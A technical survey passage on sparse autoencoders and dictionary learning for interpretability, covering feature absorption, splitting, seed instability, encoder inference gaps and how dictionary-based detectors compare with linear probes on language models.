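In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model whose activations have 768 numbers. They trained each SAE on 300 million tokens. The dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 components. The average squared error fell from 2.72 for the smallest dictionary to 1.14 for the largest, while the average number of active components stayed between 35 and 44.

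The training objective does not refer to concepts, so a component comes to represent one only if doing so helps reconstruct many activations from a few vectors.

### Factorising a matrix of activations

The sound detectors learned their dictionaries by NMF, and the same method works on networks whose activations are never negative. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) applied it to image classifiers in *CRAFT*. They collected images that the network assigned to one class, including those it misclassified, so that the components would also cover its mistakes. They then cut the images into crops and factorised the matrix of the crops' activations into non-negative components and coefficients. For "chain saw", the components seemed to stand for the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

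Learning components without labels is useful because it can find concepts that people would be unlikely to list, such as the jeans component for chain saws. To code a new image, Fel and colleagues keep the components fixed and solve a non-negative least squares problem. There are far fewer components than dimensions, so the ambiguity of overcomplete dictionaries does not normally arise.

If a component is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorises their activations from an earlier layer, which divides the concept into sub-concepts. CRAFT's explanations improved human participants' understanding of a network in two of three test scenarios. This is evidence that the components are useful, but it doesn't measure how often they miss a concept.

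Semi-non-negative factorisation works on activations with negative entries because it requires only the coefficients to be non-negative. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) applies it to models that process both images and text, then keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the coefficients for each new input with the non-negative lasso.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-non-negative factorisation to the MLP layers of three language models. An MLP layer is the part of a transformer layer that passes each activation through a wide row of neurons, and they factorised the vectors of those neurons' values. The algorithm alternates between an exact update of the components and a multiplicative update of the coefficients. It also keeps only the largest entries of each component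 and sets the rest to zero, so each component is a small group of neurons that are active together.

In a test of detection, a language model described each component from the inputs where its coefficient was highest, then wrote five sentences that expressed the description and five neutral ones. The component's similarity to a sentence was its similarity to the best-matching token. The score was the logarithm of the component's average similarity to the expressive sentences divided by its average similarity to the neutral ones. More than three quarters of the components scored above zero. The results were comparable to those of large public SAEs and better than those of SAEs with the same number of components and training data.

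A score above zero is weak evidence that a component is a good detector, because it requires only a higher average on the concept sentences. Values for the two sets may still overlap, and five typical sentences are unlikely to include the unusual cases that a component misses. The components did better in a causal test, where adding them to the model's activations steered its text towards the described concept more effectively than adding SAE components did, and often at least as well as adding a difference of means.

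Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 components at a time. With so few, a narrow feature will probably not get its own component unless the analyst chooses texts in which it is common. Shafran and colleagues did this in one experiment by using only sentences about units of time.

### Matching latents to a label

Suppose we have an SAE and want to detect text about pathogens. We collect labelled examples with and without this feature, run the model on them, and encode each activation with the frozen SAE. We then rank the latents by how well their values separate the positive examples from the negative ones, keep the best latent, and choose a threshold for it.

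In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe for each feature and picked the latent whose encoder row had the highest cosine similarity with the probe's weights. They did this for 26 features, the first letters of words, in the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, one or two latents stood out clearly from the thousands of others. Selecting latents by their readings instead gave similar results.

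If one latent isn't enough, the analyst can use several. In k-sparse probing, the analyst first trains a classifier with an L1 penalty on all the latents, then keeps the k latents with the largest weights and trains a new classifier on those alone, leaving the dictionary unchanged.

The examples used to choose a latent can't also be used to estimate its accuracy. If 131,072 latents had random readings, each would have a 1 in 12,870 chance of ranking eight positive examples above eight negative ones, so about ten would look perfect by chance. Real latents are mostly zero and are not random, so the number would differ, but a latent could still look accurate by chance. Chanin and colleagues set aside a fifth of their words for testing.

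### Why a readable label is not enough

Many published SAEs come with a written label for each latent, but searching these labels for "pathogen" doesn't replace testing the latents on labelled examples. The labels are usually based on the texts on which the latent fires most strongly. If all of those texts concern pathogens, strong firing is good evidence of the feature, but they don't show how often the feature is present while the latent is silent.

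Some researchers also score the labels. A language model reads texts on which the latent fired and texts on which it did not, and uses the label to guess which is which. If the texts on which it did not fire are a random sample, the score reveals little about how often the latent misses the feature. Suppose 1% of texts concern pathogens and the latent fires on only half of them. About 0.5% of the texts on which it does not fire then concern pathogens, so a sample of 100 would probably contain none. The label would get a nearly perfect score even though the latent misses half the texts about pathogens.

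Precision and recall measure these errors separately. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. In the first-letter test, SAEs with few active latents tended to have high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have low precision and high recall. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was best with 25–50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, but no SAE matched the probes.

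### Absorption: a general latent that skips specific cases

One latent in a Gemma sparse autoencoder (SAE) seems to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, so if it never fired on other words, it would miss about a third of the words that start with S. One of the words it misses is "short", although the model can spell "short" and a probe classifies it correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found that a different latent, which fires on variants of the word "short", supplies the missing information. Its component has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the latent fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Setting this latent to zero affected the model's spelling of "short" much more than setting any other latent to zero. The effect disappeared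 when the researchers removed the S direction from its component before setting the latent to zero.

They call this absorption, and they prove that sparsity encourages it. Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "short", both of length one and orthogonal. The activation for "short" is u + v, and for other words with S it is u. Consider an SAE with these weights, where δ is between 0 and 1:

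| Latent | Encoder row | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with S | u − δv | u |
| "short" | v | v + δu |

On an ordinary word with S, the code is (1, 0), which is correct. On "short", the code is (1 − δ, 1), and the reconstruction is (1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the coefficients add up to 2 − δ, so training pushes δ towards 1, where the general latent is zero on "short".

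In this proof, the second component can have a length greater than one. If we fix its length at one, it becomes (u + v)/√2 at full absorption, with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. This gives a penalty that is still lower than the correct code's penalty of 2.

In a simulation, the general feature was present in 25% of the inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE learned the absorbed solution, so its latent for the general feature missed the fifth of cases where the specific feature was also present. The SAE recovered all the features when they occurred independently.

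When absorption is complete, solving for the coefficients again still gives the general component u a coefficient of zero, because the only exact code for u + v over the components u and (u + v)/√2 is (0, √2). The inner product of u + v with u is 1, however, so it detects the feature, as it did with the near-duplicates "pathogen" and "pathogens".

Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature's strength varied slightly in the simulation, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs with both features, and did not fire if the general feature's strength was 0.75. When 5% of the specific feature's occurrences came without the general one, the latent's activation fell from 1 to 0.67. A threshold chosen on ordinary cases could miss these weaker activations.

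To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the latents chosen for the letter fired. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on its spelling and overlapped with the probe's direction. This method probably underestimates absorption, since it excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents share the feature. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or with fewer latents active at once.

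An analyst can add the absorbing latents to the detector once they are known. They are easy to find for first letters, because anyone can label every word in the vocabulary. In a detector for pathogens, a particular virus might have its own latent that absorbs the general feature, and the analyst would notice only if the labelled examples included that virus. The same could happen to a monitor for deception if one kind of deception had its own latent.

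### Splitting and composition

A general feature may also be split across several latents. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for words starting with L, one for the capital letter and one for lower case. A classifier that used both had a clearly higher F1 score than one that used either alone. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier example in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three latents in a larger SAE, one firing on letters, one on digits and one on encoded plain text.

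In splitting, several dictionary components each cover part of a feature. This is easier to handle than absorption. The components together cover the whole feature, so k-sparse probing with a slightly larger k can find them.

Shafran and colleagues argue that splitting may reflect how the network builds concepts. In GPT-2 Large, they found neurons shared by the components for all seven days of the week, and others specific to one day. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the model's scores for all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. If the network represents Monday as "weekday" plus something specific, a dictionary can reasonably contain a component for Monday, one for each part, or all three.

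Larger dictionaries also combine unrelated features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six components are enough to represent each colour and shape separately, so a blue square uses two of them. A dictionary with nine components can instead have one for each combination, so every input uses only one. This is sparser, but no single component represents blue, so a detector for blue would have to add up the three components for blue shapes.

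Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second SAE on the components of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 components and reconstructed each of the 49,152 components of a GPT-2 SAE from about four of them on average. The component for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right component from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

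The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the components, so nearly half of their content is not a combination of these parts. The multiple-choice test was also fairly easy, because the four wrong answers were random latents. But the parts closely resembled the components of ordinary SAEs about the size of the meta-SAE, which suggests that large dictionaries combine the features of small ones.

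The number of latents the SAE can activate at once probably affects this. Across the SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained, the dictionary grew 128-fold while the number of active latents hardly changed, which strongly favours combinations. Allowing more active latents can help, as it did with the "a" feature of Peng and colleagues, but allowing too many lowers precision.

A small dictionary, by contrast, may lack the feature altogether. Leask and colleagues found that 657 of the 1,536 components in their second-smallest SAE had no close match in the SAE half its size. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest components in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Inserting such unmatched components into the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstructions, so the components carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Leask and colleagues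 conclude that no single size is right and recommend trying several for each task.

### Different seeds give different components

The random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights affects which components it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and its component were both matched to those of the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

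SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model, when each SAE had 32,768 latents. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents per SAE, they shared 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

Unshared latents had worse labels on average, but some were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on short runs of characters inside longer words. An analyst looking for a latent that detects such citations could therefore find one with one seed but not with another.

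The overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for more active latents, and higher after longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the training objective. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues doesn't rule out such disagreement, because trained SAEs don't fit every activation exactly.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable latents carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activation and to predict the next token. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface forms in the text. Individual unstable latents did not recur across runs, but together they occupied similar low-dimensional regions of the activation space. Dictionaries trained from two different seeds may therefore span the same plane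 with different axes. A classifier on several latents could then work with either dictionary, even if no single latent does.

This is moderately reassuring for common features but less so for rare ones, which are often the features a safety monitor is meant to detect.

### Training without an encoder

An SAE's encoder gives imperfect coefficients, and training then adjusts the dictionary to fit them. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspected that this contributes to the disagreement between seeds. Their method, ConSDL, returns to classical sparse coding and has no encoder. It repeats four steps:

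1. Keep the dictionary fixed and compute non-negative coefficients for each activation with FISTA.
2. Refit the non-zero coefficients without the L1 penalty, to undo the shrinkage.
3. Find pairs of components that are active on the same input and have a cosine similarity above a set margin.
4. Keep the coefficients fixed and update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error plus a penalty on those pairs.

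The second and fourth steps were essential. On Pythia-160M, sparse coding alone left 9,767 of 12,288 components dead. Refitting revived all of them but produced 3,191 near-duplicates, which the similarity penalty removed.

On artificial data with a known dictionary, ConSDL recovered the components and coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Ordinary SAEs did well with small dictionaries but failed when the dictionary was large or some features were much rarer than others.

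For real activations, the researchers used two image models and two language models, with three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. They trained each configuration with three seeds and matched the components between runs. Matched components had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and their coefficients had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for six kinds of SAE, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best SAE on each measure, so the improvement is mainly in the coefficients.

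More consistent dictionaries were not better at detecting known features. Choi and colleagues ran k-sparse probing on 113 yes-or-no text classification tasks, using dictionaries of 12,288 components with about 128 active at a time. The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Pythia-160M, best latent | Pythia-160M, best five | GPT-2 Small, best latent | GPT-2 Small, best five |
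|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Top-k SAE | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| SAE with a matching pursuit encoder | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| ConSDL | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

ConSDL scored about the same as the ordinary SAEs and slightly below the top-k version in three of the four columns. The SAE with a matching pursuit encoder had the lowest scores, although its components agreed across seeds almost as well as ConSDL's, so agreement across seeds evidently does not ensure good detection. Five latents did better than one for every method, as we would expect if many of the features are split across latents.

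Agreement between seeds would not reveal absorption either. In the simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the absorbed solution has the lowest loss, so every seed could converge on it and the general latent would miss the same cases each time. In the artificial data for ConSDL, agreement correlated strongly with correctness (0.90 for components and 0.99 for coefficients). But the features in that data occurred independently of one another, so absorption, which requires dependent features, could not arise.

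ConSDL also takes more compute to train than an SAE. Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models and don't claim that the gains extend to models with billions of parameters.

ConSDL's components are often narrower than an SAE's, which may be a disadvantage for detecting broad features. In the image model CLIP, a small ConSDL dictionary had one component for golden retrievers. It corresponded to six components in a dictionary four times as large, for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. The ReLU and top-k SAEs kept a nearly identical retriever component at both sizes. With the larger dictionary, detecting a retriever may therefore require six ConSDL components but only one SAE latent.

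## When detection fails, is the dictionary or the inference at fault?

A detector built on an SAE can miss a feature for two reasons. The dictionary may have no component that points in the feature's direction, or the encoder may give the wrong coefficient to a component that does. Fixing the first fault requires new components, while a better solver can fix the second without changing the dictionary.

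The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by using a trained encoder instead of running a new optimisation for each activation. The term refers to optimising once, during training, rather than again for every input. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

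"Optimal" here means the best code over the given dictionary, which can still misrepresent the feature. In the absorption example, the optimal code for "short" gave the "starts with S" component a coefficient of zero, so even an encoder with no amortisation gap would miss the feature.

### Keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder

To tell whether the dictionary or the inference is at fault, we can keep a trained SAE's dictionary but replace its encoder with a solver that finds the coefficients for each activation. The dictionary is unchanged, so any improvement comes from the inference. If a good solver still gives poor coefficients, the dictionary is more likely at fault.

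Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran this test in 2024, with gradient pursuit as the solver, to find out why their Gated SAEs did better than ordinary ones. They measured how well the language model predicted text when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. On their scale, a vector of zeros scores 0% and a perfect reconstruction scores 100%. Gradient pursuit did better than the encoders, but the difference was smaller for the Gated SAE, so part of the Gated SAE's advantage came from better inference. Its dictionary was only slightly better.

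In the same test, the researchers were surprised to find that dictionaries from ordinary SAEs trained with about 100 active components beat those trained with about 10, even when gradient pursuit could use only 10. The sparsity that suits an encoder during training may therefore not produce the best dictionary for a solver.

Two inference methods can reconstruct activations about equally well but select different components. Mendoza-Smith compared the encoder of an SAE whose components each had seven non-zero entries with the version of OMP that selects all 64 components at once and then refits them. The refit lowered the relative reconstruction error by only 0.024, but the two methods agreed on 82% of the components, so about a dozen of the 64 features reported as present would depend on the method.

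### Why one pass can't recover every code

O'Neill and colleagues prove that no one-pass encoder can recover every sparse code. Their proof starts by assuming that there are more features than dimensions and that any two features can be active together. Before the ReLU, each latent has some response to one unit of each feature. These responses form a table with a row for each latent and a column for each feature.

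1. The diagonal entries must be 1, so that each latent reports its own feature correctly.
2. The other entries must be zero or negative, so that the ReLU removes them.
3. If features i and j are both active at one unit, latent i receives 1 plus its response to j. It must still report 1, so its response to j must be exactly zero.
4. The same holds for every pair, which makes the table an identity matrix of rank m.
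5. The table is also the product of the encoder matrix and the dictionary, WD. Its rank can't exceed d, which is smaller than m, so no such encoder exists.

In the earlier example with three components in two dimensions, three latents would have to respond independently to three features based on two numbers.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of all sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it doesn't contradict older results in which one-pass encoders recover most codes drawn from a random distribution. The argument also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers. A detector doesn't need exact recovery, since it only has to place the coefficient on the right side of a threshold. The proof therefore shows that a gap exists, but not that it causes many detection errors on ordinary inputs.

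### How large the gap was in simulations

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues created artificial activations from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To calculate it, they paired each estimated coefficient with one true feature, computed the correlation between the two across inputs, and averaged these correlations. A score of 1 means perfect recovery apart from the scale of each coefficient.

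When the researchers supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than an ordinary SAE encoder. Optimising the codes separately for each input, starting from those the SAE produced, scored highest.

When the methods had to learn the dictionary, replacing the SAE's encoder with fresh optimisation no longer improved its score much, so better inference evidently helps most when the dictionary is right. Sparse coding, which learned its own dictionary by alternating between coefficients and components, recovered the codes more than 10% better than the other methods. Its dictionary was also about 10% closer to the true one than the SAE's.

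O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 Small, each with its own dictionary of 16,896 components. GPT-4o labeled 500 components per method and then scored the labels. The median F1 score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding.

This is some evidence that a more complex encoder need not produce less interpretable components. It is weak evidence about the amortisation gap, because the dictionaries differed as well as the encoders. The sparse coding result is also hard to interpret, because its reconstructions were worse than the SAE's and O'Neill and colleagues suspect they had not trained it well enough. Like other label scores, these scores are a poor guide to how often a component misses its concept.

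### Building the encoder from several steps

An SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together, so weak inference during training can produce a poor dictionary. Costa and colleagues argue that this happens in one-pass SAEs. A single pass is guaranteed in theory to find the right components only if they overlap little, so training favours nearly orthogonal components even if the true features overlap.

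This complicates the replacement test. A solver brought in after training may fail because the original encoder caused training to produce a poor dictionary. ConSDL, described in the previous section, removes the encoder from training for this reason.

Costa and colleagues keep an encoder but build it from the steps of matching pursuit. Their MP-SAE runs a fixed number of these steps, and training adjusts the dictionary through all of them. It uses the same components for selection and reconstruction, so it has no separate encoder weights and about half as many parameters.

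The MP-SAE reconstructed images of handwritten digits better than four one-pass SAEs at every sparsity level tested. It kept improving as its dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. Its first steps tended to select components that resembled whole digits, and later steps added individual pen strokes. This order could suit features that form a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "dog".

The MP-SAE assumes that features can explain an activation one after another, with each new component orthogonal to what the earlier ones have explained. This may be a poor assumption for features without a hierarchy, and the companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical*, does not present the MP-SAE as a generally better design.

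Better reconstruction hasn't led to better detection in the available tests on language models. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that MP-SAEs on Gemma-2-2B reconstructed activations better than one-pass SAEs but did worse at sparse probing and took much longer to train. This agrees with the low probing scores Choi and colleagues found on two smaller models. The natural gradient flow paper also cites a more favourable result from Sun and colleagues (2026), who found that fresh or partly fresh inference on Pythia-160M made probes for particular concepts more selective.

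### Testing combinations that training left out

Average accuracy on familiar data can hide that an encoder relies on which features usually occur together. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations with known features and a known dictionary. They created between 50 and 10,000 features, gave each active feature a random value between 0 and 1, and combined the features using a random dictionary with fewer dimensions than features.

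The task was to report whether feature 1 had a value above 0.5. Whenever feature 1 was active in training, all the other active features came from the first half of the list. In the test, they all came from the second half. The second-half features appeared in training only when feature 1 was inactive. Similarly, a pathogen detector might be trained on data that mentions pathogens only in scientific articles, then tested on poems that mention them.

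Feature 1 was active in every test input, and its value exceeded 0.5 about half the time, so a method that detected only the feature's presence would score about 50%. The task is harder than most detection tasks because it depends on the feature's value.

### Why a straight boundary can bend

A linear probe can be perfect in training and still fail this test. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show why with three features in two dimensions. We can work through a case where the directions are 120 degrees apart:

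a₁ = (2, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The training data includes features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together. The only linear probe that makes no errors on these pairs has the reading vector (0.5, 0.29) and a threshold of 0.5. Its responses to one unit of features 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and −0.5, respectively. The negative response to feature 3 causes no errors in training, because feature 3 occurs only when feature 1 is absent and the correct answer is "no".

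When features 1 and 3 occur together, the reading becomes z₁ − 0.5z₃. If z₁ = 0.7 and z₃ = 0.6, the reading is 0.4, and the probe misses feature 1. Over all values of z₁ and z₃ between 0 and 1, the probe misses half the inputs in which feature 1 exceeds 0.5. It raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 75%. The general formula that Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive gives the same figure.

Training on all three pairs would not solve the problem. The correct boundary is a line parallel to a₂ for inputs with features 1 and 2, and a line parallel to a₃ for inputs with features 1 and 3. These lines meet at (1, 0), so the full boundary has a bend that no linear probe can match. A sparse non-negative fit handles both cases. In the example, the activation is (1.1, −0.52), and its only exact non-negative code with at most two features is the correct one, (0.7, 0, 0.6).

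### What happened on the new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared several ways of obtaining the dictionary and the coefficients. For each, they trained the same kind of classifier on the coefficients. They trained the linear probe directly on the activations.

With the true dictionary, FISTA reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features, so the activations still contained the information. Classical dictionary learning, with FISTA as its solver, also worked well with up to 500 features, reaching 0.92 compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. The SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

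Classical dictionary learning fell behind the probe when there were many more features. At 10,000 features, its MCC was about 0.3. It did almost as badly on familiar combinations of features as on new ones, which suggests that the problem was the dictionary rather than the solver's ability to handle new ones.

More data helped classical dictionary learning but not the SAEs. With 100 features, 10 of them active, classical dictionary learning's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and top-k SAEs never exceeded about 0.45, even with up to 100,000 examples, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse as the data increased.

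### Replacing only one part at a time

These comparisons change both the dictionary and the inference, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran FISTA on the frozen SAE dictionaries. The table gives approximate MCC scores. The score for classical dictionary learning applies only to the sizes where that method worked.

| Dictionary | Method for the coefficients | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | 0.95 |
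| Classical dictionary learning | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
| SAE | FISTA | 0.15–0.4 |
| SAE | SAE encoder | 0.15–0.4 |

Replacing the encoder made little difference, while replacing the dictionary made a large one. Starting FISTA from the encoder's output didn't help either, because FISTA converged to the same solution.

The SAE components mostly pointed in the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, their average cosine similarity to the true components was about 0.2–0.35, and classical dictionary learning did no better. The top-k SAE activated the right number of features, about ten, but only 3% of them were correct.

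With 100 features, the top-k SAE was an exception. Its components had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and FISTA on its dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. But only about half the components its encoder selected were correct, and the encoder's own codes scored no more than 0.45 in the experiment on training data. If the two experiments are comparable, the encoder was the main problem here.

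Another result is evidence that the encoder is at fault. In the example with three features, adding a hidden layer to the SAE's encoder made recovery nearly perfect on the training pairs, but the encoder still assigned activations from the withheld pair to combinations it had seen in training. A small gap on familiar data therefore does not guarantee a small gap on unusual data.

The SAEs may have learned poor dictionaries partly because of how the researchers trained them. When ten of the 100 features were active, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90. Their sparsity penalty during training was a thousand times smaller than FISTA's. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried other penalties for FISTA, which raised some scores from 0.25 to 0.4 but left them far below the score with the true dictionary. So FISTA's penalty wasn't the cause of the low scores, but a stronger penalty during SAE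 training might still have produced better dictionaries.

### Where the paper disagrees with itself

The paper gives two figures for the lowest MCC with the true dictionary, 0.95 in its results and 0.83 in its conclusion. Both sections report an accuracy of about 0.97, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the detection result. The paper also gives two limits for successful dictionary learning, 500 and 1,000 features.

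According to the main text, the dictionary is at fault, but according to an appendix on the number of dimensions, the encoder is the bottleneck. The evidence in the appendix is that SAEs score below both classical dictionary learning and FISTA with the true dictionary. Because those methods differ from SAEs in both dictionary and inference, the comparison can't show which one causes the lower scores. The main text has the stronger case because the test with frozen dictionaries can separate the two.

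Even so, the main text may understate what better inference can do. The main text reports no meaningful gain from replacing the encoder, but another appendix reports consistent gains, especially on new combinations. The paper is also unclear about the top-k SAE. One passage says its advantage disappears with large dictionaries, while a figure caption says its components stay above a similarity of 0.9 at every size. If the caption is right, the encoder could cause more of the failures than the main text suggests.

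### Small margins on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested classical dictionary learning on two language models, using eight text classification tasks, including identifying a person's profession from a biography and the sentiment of a product review. For each method, they trained a classifier on the codes and tested it on new texts.

| Model | Sparse coding | SAE | Linear probe |
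|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding beat the top-k SAE on all eight tasks, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points. It beat the probe on six, by at most 0.38 points. The average lead over the probe was 0.17 points on both models. For Pythia-70M, which was tested on 1,000 texts per task, that is fewer than two more correct answers per task.

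The results show that solving for each input is feasible with 16,384 components. The reported comparison on Gemma-2-2B has no frozen-dictionary version, so we can't tell whether the SAE scored lower because of its dictionary or its encoder. The Pythia-70M dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens, compared with 300 million for the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, so they are a weak test of what either method can learn.

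These tasks also don't test new combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge that no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text, and they leave building one to future work. The evidence for the large advantage over probes on new combinations therefore comes only from artificial data.

### Finding the fault in a real model

The simulations show that a wrong dictionary can make detection fail whatever the solver, but not that this is the usual cause in language models. The simulated features had random directions and the activations were exact sums, whereas a trained network may arrange its features differently and leave a large residual. SAEs trained with different seeds learn different dictionaries, which is indirect evidence against the dictionaries, since two substantially different ones can't both match the model's features one for one.

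Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe an argument that a network probably can't use features that only an iterative algorithm can recover, because its layers apply much simpler operations to activations. They regard this as an open question. If the argument is right, better inference might find few additional features that affect the model's behaviour, although it could still correct the coefficients of those that do.

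The true dictionary of a real model is unknown, so nobody can run FISTA on it. An analyst with labelled examples can still compare how well the SAE's encoder, a solver on the SAE's frozen dictionary, and a linear probe detect the feature in the same activations. The comparison should include examples without the feature, because a solver can reduce misses just by activating more components.

- If the solver detects the feature reliably and the encoder does not, the inference is at fault.
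- If both miss it but the probe finds it, the activation contains the information and the chosen component fails to isolate it. The feature may be missing from the dictionary, split across several components or absorbed by a more specific one.
- If the probe fails too, the comparison can't locate the fault. The feature may be absent from that layer, or reading it may require a non-linear method.

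The answer applies only to the kinds of examples in the comparison. To learn whether a detector for pathogens works on poems, the analyst has to test it on held-out poems about pathogens.

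## Do dictionary detectors work better than a linear probe?

An analyst who has labelled examples of a feature can skip the dictionary and train a linear probe. In most large comparisons, the probe detected the feature at least as well as the dictionary did. The dictionary did better in some, but some of these leads shrank when researchers gave the probe the same advantages, such as the same way of combining readings across a text.

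### Thresholds and AUROC

Both methods need a threshold to turn a dictionary coefficient or a probe's output into a decision about whether the feature is present. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more true cases. Most comparisons report the AUROC, which summarises this trade-off across all thresholds and so doesn't require choosing one.

A small difference in AUROC can mean a large difference in how many true cases a detector finds at a given false alarm rate. Suppose the readings with and without the feature both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If we allow false alarms on 1% of the inputs without the feature, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 finds about 30% of the true cases, and one with 0.96 finds about 56%. Finding 95% of the true cases requires an AUROC of about 0.9975.

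### Rare features

If a feature is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its error rates are low. Suppose one input in 1,000 has the feature, and the detector finds 95% of those inputs but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 that have the feature and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 that don't. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

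Finding all 100 true cases would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 9.1%, so the false-alarm rate matters far more here. It would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the feature is.

A probe's output can be misleading for the same reason. Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of examples with and without the feature. If such a probe gives accurate probabilities on balanced data, an output of 0.999 means only a 50% chance that the feature is present when one input in 1,000 has it.

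A detector with many false alarms can still work as a first filter. In the example, a slower, more accurate method would then have to check only about 1% of the inputs.

### Combining the readings from many tokens

A language model has a separate activation at each token, but the analyst usually wants one classification for the whole text. Three common choices are to use the detector's score at the last token, the mean of its scores across all tokens, or the maximum.

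Suppose a 200-token text mentions a pathogen briefly, with a reading of 5 at four tokens and 0 at the rest. The maximum is 5, but the mean is only 0.1, which is lower than the mean for a harmless text with a reading of 0.2 at every token. The last token has a reading of 0 unless the model has carried the information forward to it.

The maximum has the opposite weakness, since one false reading is enough to cause a false alarm. If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false reading, a text of 1,000 tokens would raise a false alarm almost 10% of the time. The analyst therefore has to choose the threshold using the maxima of whole texts, not the readings of single tokens.

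In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared these choices on images and texts. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on the token activations of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which processes both. They then chose the best layer and threshold for each way of combining the readings. The table gives F1 scores for two collections of photographs (COCO and Pascal), one of student essays (PERSUADE) and one of texts labelled with emotions (GoEmotions).

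| Dataset | Last token | Mean | Summary token | Asking the model | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Pascal | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
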